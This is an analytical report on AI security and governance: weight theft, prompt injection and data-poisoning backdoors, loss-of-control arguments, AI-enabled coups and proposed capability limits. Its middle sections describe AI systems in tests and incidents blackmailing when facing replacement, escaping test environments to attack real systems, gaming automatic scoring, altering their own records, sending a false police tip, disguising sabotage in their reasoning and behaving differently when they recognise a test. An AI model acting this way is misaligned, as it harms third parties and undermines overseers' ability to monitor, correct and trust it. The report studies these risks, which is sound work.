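
Developers do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If this one person's guess is about right, a state that made a laboratory's weights a top priority could probably get them. Higher security slows research because engineers have to wait for permissions and cannot move files freely, so a developer in a close race has a reason to put it off.

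Chinese developers may be no better protected. The blogger multipliercg points out in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that most known Chinese frontier models are open-weight, so their weights have not needed guarding. A developer that starts keeping its best models private will need to build new defences.

Research ideas are even harder to protect. According to another RAND report, they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so nobody can keep them all on one secure server. An engineer who couldn't memorize the trillion numbers in a model can still remember a better training method after leaving.

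| What the follower obtains | What it can do | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of a public model | Copy some of its skills | A base model and chips to train it |
| Open weights | Run and modify the whole model | Chips to run it |
| Stolen weights | The same, even for a secret model | Chips to run it |
| Stolen research ideas | Train equally good models of its own | Far more chips, and time |

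China's shortage of chips limits what it could do with any of these, but it limits the use of stolen weights least. So if the export controls succeed, they make theft more attractive, and the United States would need to improve its laboratories' security at the same time.

### Tampering

RAND's levels measure protection against copying, and its report deliberately leaves out tampering. If a spy copies a model, the owner loses some of its lead but still has a working system. Someone who tampers with the system that runs a power grid or plans an army's supplies could make it serve an enemy, and the owner might not find out until a crisis.

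Hidden instructions are the simplest form of tampering because they leave the model unchanged. Language models receive orders and information in the same stream of text, so a model may mistake a sentence in a document for a command from its user. The American advisory accuses MiniMax of using such text to try to convince Anthropic's coding agent that it was a MiniMax product. The alleged purpose was commercial, but the same method could be used against a military intelligence system, since much of the text it processes is written by the enemy. A deceived system that can only write summaries may mislead an officer, who can check other sources. If the system can also redirect supplies, a person or a separate system that has not read the same text needs to approve the order.

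Poisoned training data can change how a model behaves from the start. Developers collect much of their data from public websites or buy it from brokers, so they cannot know who wrote it all or why. An attacker might want a model that behaves normally until a particular word or situation triggers a change. Tests are poor at finding such faults. If a fault appears in one of every million inputs, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and a million tests have only a 63% chance. An attacker would also choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try.

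Keeping records of where data came from and who changed it helps guard against tampering. This becomes more important as AI takes over AI research, because a corrupted model that prepares data or writes code for its successor could pass the fault on. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can also spread faults. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so neither a developer copying a rival's model nor an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying can be sure the answers are sound.

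Hardware can be compromised anywhere between the designer and the data centre. An AI computer may combine an American design, a Taiwanese processor, Korean memory and software from dozens of suppliers, and few buyers can inspect all of it. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trust because nobody can be sure who has handled them. A bill in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they stay where they are supposed to be. That could expose smugglers, but foreign buyers would reasonably worry that the chips might do more than report their location.

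Insiders can get around many of these protections because their jobs require access. The most sensitive permission in an AI company may be the ability to change a model that others already rely on, which matters more for tampering than the ability to read it. Banks and nuclear forces require two people for their most dangerous actions. AI developers could do the same for changes to training data, weights and safeguards, and keep records that neither person can erase. Vetting also helps, though strict rules would exclude some of the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on.

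An organisation can also compute a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It can then prove that the model in use is the one it approved, but not that the approved model was free of hidden faults. Keeping an older, well-tested version in reserve gives some protection against such faults. But an army that switched to it would be weaker against an enemy with newer models.

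## Loss of control, and control by a few

Security analysts usually ask which state has a weapon and how that state might use it. Those questions are enough for a missile, which has no aims of its own and needs crews and officers, who may refuse to launch it. A superhuman AI system could choose its own way to reach a goal and could also do the crew's work. Analysts therefore also have to ask whether anyone controls the system, and whether the people who do could use it against everyone else, including their fellow citizens.

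Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Amadori and colleagues find that those who expect this describe scenarios ranging from a sudden takeover by a superintelligence that had seemed cooperative to a slow, irreversible transfer of economic, political and social functions to AI.

The argument that people could lose control of AI has four premises. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. Whatever its goals, an AI can usually pursue them better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A system far more capable than people could succeed in gaining resources and preventing shutdown. Its jobs in the economy and the armed forces would give it the access it needs.

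### What training teaches

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a model. They reward behaviour they can measure and hope it stands for what they want. A model rewarded for reports that its supervisors approve of may learn to be accurate or to please them, and its behaviour won't show which until a supervisor is wrong about something. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so a system could act very differently in a new setting.

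Training can also produce behavior that developers did not intend. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which a model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat on them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though no one had trained it to do any of these things.

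An optimist can reply that most bad behaviour in current models looks like excessive zeal. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules, Anthropic was fairly confident that it was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. Developers might correct that as they correct other faults. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* objects that researchers have feared this failure for decades, since a much more powerful system told to solve the climate crisis might consider getting rid of people, even if it didn't hate them. Some writers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at good values by itself, but Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute this, and that a system could know what was right and still not do it.

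### Resources and shutdown

An AI that is trying to cure cancer, make money or win a war will fail if someone switches it off, and it will probably work faster with more computing power. Many researchers therefore expect systems with very different goals to seek the same means. Rendall and colleagues add that competition could have a similar effect, because states whose AI does not accumulate power may lose influence to states whose AI does.

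Tests in 2025 seemed to confirm the fear. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios set in a simulated company, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, The Jerusalem Post reported. Other developers' models behaved similarly. Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and it says newer models no longer do it (Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

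If that explanation is right, the model was imitating stories, and the tests are weaker evidence that almost any goal leads to self-preservation. The harm to a blackmail victim would be much the same either way. The behaviour has also not disappeared completely. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that went against a user's instructions to protect another model or influence an evaluation.

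A better objection is that power is useful only for some goals. An AI booking a flight gains nothing from controlling a power grid, and one whose task ends on Friday gains little from resources it can't use until Monday. Developers could build systems for short, limited jobs. But the jobs that governments and companies would most like to hand over, such as running a business or deterring an enemy, are large and have no end date.

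A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which Rendall and colleagues cite, concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

### Whether a system could get its way

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume, as people often do, that humans could shut down a superintelligence, because it would have a strong incentive to prevent this. They suggest it could spread copies of itself, persuade people to leave it running, or win over a foreign government with little to lose. They compare people trying to control such a system to gorillas trying to control people.

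The comparison assumes that AI would surpass us by as much as we surpass gorillas, which sceptics such as Thorstad doubt. If they are right that self-improvement will slow down, AI might become better than the best experts without opening nearly so wide a gap. It would then face opponents with armies, physical access to every power station, and AI of their own. A frontier model also takes up terabytes and needs expensive chips, so it could not hide on an ordinary laptop. And some things, such as how a battle will go, may be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much.

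Large numbers of AIs could make up for part of this. A million copies that each work faster than a person could be dangerous even if no single copy had overwhelming abilities, particularly if they can coordinate. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, whether superintelligent or not. They could expect such AI to emerge without expecting it to defeat humans.

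How capable an AI would have to be to take control depends on what people have already handed over to it. A system that runs ports, payments and an army's supplies does not need to break into them. People could limit its access by splitting up the work and requiring approval for important actions, but this gets harder as they come to depend on the system. A gradual loss of control therefore requires a much less capable AI than a sudden takeover, though it also gives people more time to notice.

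Even then, trying to regain control could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma between people and AI, in which people fear the AI will get the upper hand and the AI anticipates that they may shut it down. Each side could have a reason to act first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

### Whether failures will show early

Many who are less worried about losing control of AI expect systems to fail in small ways before any fails catastrophically, which would let developers learn in time. If monitors catch only 10% of a system's attempts to do something forbidden, they have a 99% chance of catching it at least once in 44 attempts. But this assumes a careless system, and one that could tell when the monitors would miss it might try only once.

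There were many early failures in 2026. The most serious began when OpenAI tested how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them without the safeguards in its public products and gave them a long time to work on problems that the test's makers thought might be impossible. In July the AI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

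OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that some 700 of these agents joined the attack. Emily Forlini reports in Fortune (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that it would accept answers they had already obtained by cheating. Some also altered the records of what they had done.

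The agents sought access, concealed their actions and recruited one another for a test score. This supports the premise that ordinary goals can lead a system to seek power over other people's computers, but it does not show that the agents aimed to keep that power after the test ended.

The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. The failure did show early, but the victim noticed it before the developer did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. OpenAI has since monitored the agents' reasoning and actions more closely and isolated models under test more strictly. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be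 able to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for causes.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its cyber tests.

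Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told in a contractor's exercises that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of 481 million transcripts, that found nothing else as serious. The second search is less reassuring than its size suggests, because Claude probably had no chance to do anything similar in most of those transcripts, and Anthropic relied on Claude to review the suspicious ones.

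Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes failures that were milder and closer to everyday use. During evaluations and internal work, Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. Among other things, the models submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that these actions had "minimal real-world impact".

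In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited several risky actions, but not submitting forms. Investigators never saw the tip because it went into the site's spam. Anthropic didn't tell the police about it until October, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop, and says it is changing Claude's training (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), by the Associated Press). It briefed the White House and told each agency involved. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)).

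Anthropic has built a program that monitors its test environments for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### Tests that models recognise

Developers hope to find dangerous tendencies before release, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a finding the institute published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (The figure matches the one from the 2025 blackmail tests only by coincidence.)

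Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real jobs, but never when it suspects it is being tested. If it has that suspicion in 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them, and its developer will think it is 25 times safer than it is. This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and still act as usual.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. It uses tools that examine a model's internal workings to find the share of audit transcripts in which this awareness seems to have shaped a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong author cheema complains that Anthropic does not say whether the awareness made the model behave better or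 worse, or by how much.

A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or more reckless because it thinks nothing is real. Recklessness could explain the four hacking cases, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like AISI's. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

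Developers can monitor models in real use as well as in tests. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argues that control should rest mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Monitors often read the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In AISI's tests, when Mythos Preview continued sabotage that it had already reasoned about, its visible work disguised the sabotage 65% of the time, so a monitor that saw only that work could have missed it. AISI now warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor a model's reasoning are weakening.

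### From today's agents to superhuman ones

The incidents are poor evidence about a superhuman system, partly because in the worst of them people had asked models to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic says that in its four cases Claude never stopped trying to solve the exercise, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to stop the task. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The OpenAI agents did hide evidence, but they too were pursuing the task they had been given.

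A more capable model may understand better what people want, and so make fewer mistakes like the false police tip, but it may also be better at concealing what it does. If a future system behaved perfectly in every test, developers could not tell from the results whether it shared their goals or was waiting for a better opportunity to act against them. More tests of the same kind would not help, but tools that examine a model's internal workings might.

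Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If they did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that after the hacking cases, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The change reflects greater uncertainty and applies to existing models.

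### People who can refuse

An AI that always obeyed would remove the danger of losing control, but it could help a few people take or keep power without the cooperation of others. Rulers now need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin. Civil servants refused to follow his orders, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

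If a plot needs n people and each has an independent chance r of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − r)^n.

| People the plot needs | Each has a 1% chance of refusing | Each has a 5% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |

Soldiers are more likely to obey orders if they expect their comrades to, so their refusals are not independent, and a plot to seize power may survive a few of them. But AI that replaced most of the people the plot needed would make it easier to carry out.

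Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace staff with AI loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test but later obey someone else. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power.

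Davidson describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power in Wiblin's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025). Plotters could take over an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their office. The third might become possible first, because a leader who wants to get round uncooperative officials needs only AI that can do office work, whereas a coup without soldiers needs robots or drones that can hold a city.

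Workers have a slower kind of influence. 80,000 Hours, which makes the podcast, argues that industrial countries needed educated, capable citizens to compete, which helped democracy flourish, and that AGI could reverse this. If AI did most of the work, a general strike would do little harm to a government, which could also raise revenue from data centres instead of taxpayers.

Courts, regional governments, opposition parties and rival companies can detect and resist a plot if their AI is nearly as good as the plotters'. A country whose government has gathered its best AI into one secret project, perhaps to win a race, has fewer such defenders. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust the AI after getting rid of the people who could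 have helped them restrain it.

### Keeping power spread out

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

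Using several suppliers could restore some of the protection that a large staff used to give, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company. This would help less if the head of state could order all of them to comply. Audits could miss a secret loyalty for the same reason that tests miss hidden tampering. Sharing models also gives thieves more places to steal them from. Outsiders could instead use a model on the developer's computers without receiving a copy, but the developer could then cut them off during a crisis.

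Developers could also train AI to refuse plainly illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Governments may not want that, judging by the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. A more basic difficulty is that an AI that can refuse orders is harder to control and might refuse a lawful one.

One compromise is to let AI decline to act but never resist being switched off or retrained. People would then keep control of the system, and if it refused a general's order to fire on a parliament, the general would need someone else to do it. But the general could replace the AI with one that would obey, unless the law gave that decision to someone else.

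## Proposals to limit or slow the systems

People could avoid most of these dangers by not building a superhuman system until they knew how to control it. In the autumn of 2026, some developers asked for limits on what they and their rivals may build. So far there is no agreement on where to set a limit or how to catch a developer that ignores it.

### A limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future.

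They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, following Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers measure it after pretraining, when the model has learned from a huge body of text but has had no post-training. The raw model reads a text it has never seen and, at each step, gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the N tokens that actually come next had been given probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

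log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 62.5%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.47, which average 0.69, so the score is exp(0.69), or about 2. This is the same uncertainty as choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower score means the model predicts the text better, so a limit would be a score that developers promised not to go below.

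This made-up example happens to fall in the range that worries Pachocki. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, and says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

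The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently been falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 0.904. Going from that score to 0.70 would take more than nine years at the old rate and 16 months at the new one. Ord suspects that the sudden change comes from how OpenAI measures log-perplexity, since the test uses a small sample of the company's own code. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but thinks it possible.

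A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute because it accounts for better algorithms, whether people or AI made them. Better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model on the same chips, so a fixed limit on compute allows stronger models every year. Perplexity also falls gradually during training, so a developer can tell when a model is approaching the limit.

### What perplexity leaves out

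Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The best evidence for the first objection comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have nearly the same log-perplexity, but on a capability index that Kaplan uses, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

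Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index kept by Epoch AI rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that percentage holds for OpenAI and Anthropic, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially once developers who can't improve pretraining put everything into the later stages.

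Kaplan is worried about those later stages. Reinforcement learning has already taught some models to cheat and to hide it. A limit on pretraining alone could give developers a reason to do more of the training that is most likely to teach this behavior. Pachocki wrote that the limits should use perplexity "and other measurements", so the proposal could be adapted to address this problem, but nobody has worked out how.

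Developers' scores are also hard to compare, because each developer measures perplexity on its own private code and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise (the sum of the negative logarithms) of 1,000. If one developer splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, its model scores 0.80 per token. If the other splits it into 1,600, its model scores 0.625 and seems far more advanced. Davidmanheim thinks this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word.

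That problem can be solved, at least for developers that cooperate. Ivanov corrected for differences in tokens and used texts written after all the models had been trained, and the kind of text hardly affected his result. An inspector could bring a new, secret text to each company and test the raw model there. A company that deliberately makes its model look worse is harder to deal with. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

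OpenAI's proposal would bind only developers that chose to join. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

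Stricter limits need better inspection because a developer gains more by secretly breaking them. If a limit halved everyone's progress for a year and one developer secretly continued at full speed, that developer would gain six months on its rivals. At METR's recent doubling time, the length of task that models can do roughly triples in six months. Under a complete halt, the cheat would gain a full year, in which that length would grow tenfold.

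### The calls to slow down

In the month before OpenAI's proposal, several leading developers had asked, more vaguely, for a slower pace. On September 6, days after OpenAI launched its Astra model, Pachocki published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, he wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Amodei was also campaigning for slower frontier development, and Altman told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards.

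The developers want a common rule because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But a company can also safely support a rule that it expects will never be made. At the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

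Trump responded to the calls on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It asks for four layers of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The accord mentions possible future laws but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

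An agreement among the companies could also be illegal. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026). The plaintiffs face a difficulty because executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, but if the companies adopted a common perplexity limit, that would plainly be an agreement.

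Companies that agree to limit AI might violate antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that competition would endanger public safety. A friendly president's support would not be enough either, since the Court held in 1940 that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman says safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce for "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to set the limit itself, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with their rivals.

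### Agreements between states

A law in one country would still leave developers elsewhere free to continue. OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, in the same note in which they rejected "entirely automating everything", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

Governments have signed nothing close to that. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". Each signatory can decide for itself when testing is appropriate, so it could avoid testing without breaking its promise. The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call,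 but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026) that the document has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office set out the plan in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An advantage of the G20 is that it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the text until it required nothing new.

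UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23 for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). That would be very fast compared with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took about three years to negotiate and came into force in 1970, nearly two years after the first governments signed it. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, even Guterres's schedule may be too slow.

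The most important talks are between Washington and Beijing. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree*, 2026).

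An incident channel would not restrict AI systems, but it could keep one government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, and OpenAI needed days to find out that they were responsible. If they had attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might have taken it for an American operation. A government could abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident, but only a few times before the other side stopped believing it.

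Further agreement looks unlikely for now. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Xi's statement is more favorable to limits but does not commit China to any. As in the two-state game, both governments will keep racing if either one thinks disaster is unlikely.

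### Longer pauses

Some proposals go much further than a pause for one milestone. One is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The same group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. To delay such a system until 2040, developers would have to spread roughly one year's progress over thirteen. A perplexity limit that at best halves the pace would not slow progress nearly enough. Governments would also need to restrict chips and research, and both the United States and China would have to take part.

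Cheating would also be far more rewarding, because a developer who secretly worked at today's speed could do in a year what would take honest developers thirteen. Inspectors would have to find a secret project within months, and the governments would have to agree in advance on how to respond.

A moratorium would stop development altogether. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. People can support a ban without expecting AI to escape human control, for example because they fear a war over AI or a government that no longer needs its citizens. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed.

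A ban also leaves governments to define what they are banning. Nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent before someone has trained it, so a workable ban has to apply to something measurable, such as compute or perplexity. A smaller complication is that Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In official American usage, a treaty that banned "super intelligence" would therefore also ban existing AI systems such as chatbots.

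### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. A few companies make the best ones, and even fewer make the machines needed to produce them. Governments could therefore record each chip when it left the factory and check later that it was where its owner said. Large data centres show up in satellite images and use enough electricity for a power company to notice.

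The table shows how long a hidden project would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. It assumes Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed and using 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, so an equally good model needs only 1/27 of the compute after three years.

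| Chips | Power | Time today | Time for an equally good model in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 3.5 months |

The largest project here uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes and would be hard to hide. The smallest uses about as much as 1,200 homes and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. That project would be too slow to matter today, but it might not be in three years. A limit on compute therefore has to tighten over time and would eventually apply to machines that universities and mid-sized companies own.

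Electricity bills don't show what a data center's chips are doing. In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the records accounted for fingerprints picked at random. If 1% of the fingerprints came from a forbidden run, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many chips the developer had. The method requires chips that their owners can't tamper with, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust American designs or examine them closely.

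Reinforcement learning is harder to police than pretraining. Much of the work consists of a model attempting tasks repeatedly, which looks much like a model serving customers and can be spread over many sites. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers towards reinforcement learning, the training that inspectors would find hardest to recognise.

Algorithms are even harder to limit, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a few dozen chips. Governments could ban certain kinds of research, but they would depend mostly on spies and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. A small team of friends could probably keep its work secret for years. The team would still need many chips to turn a new method into a frontier model, at least until methods improved enough to remove that need.

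### The case against limits

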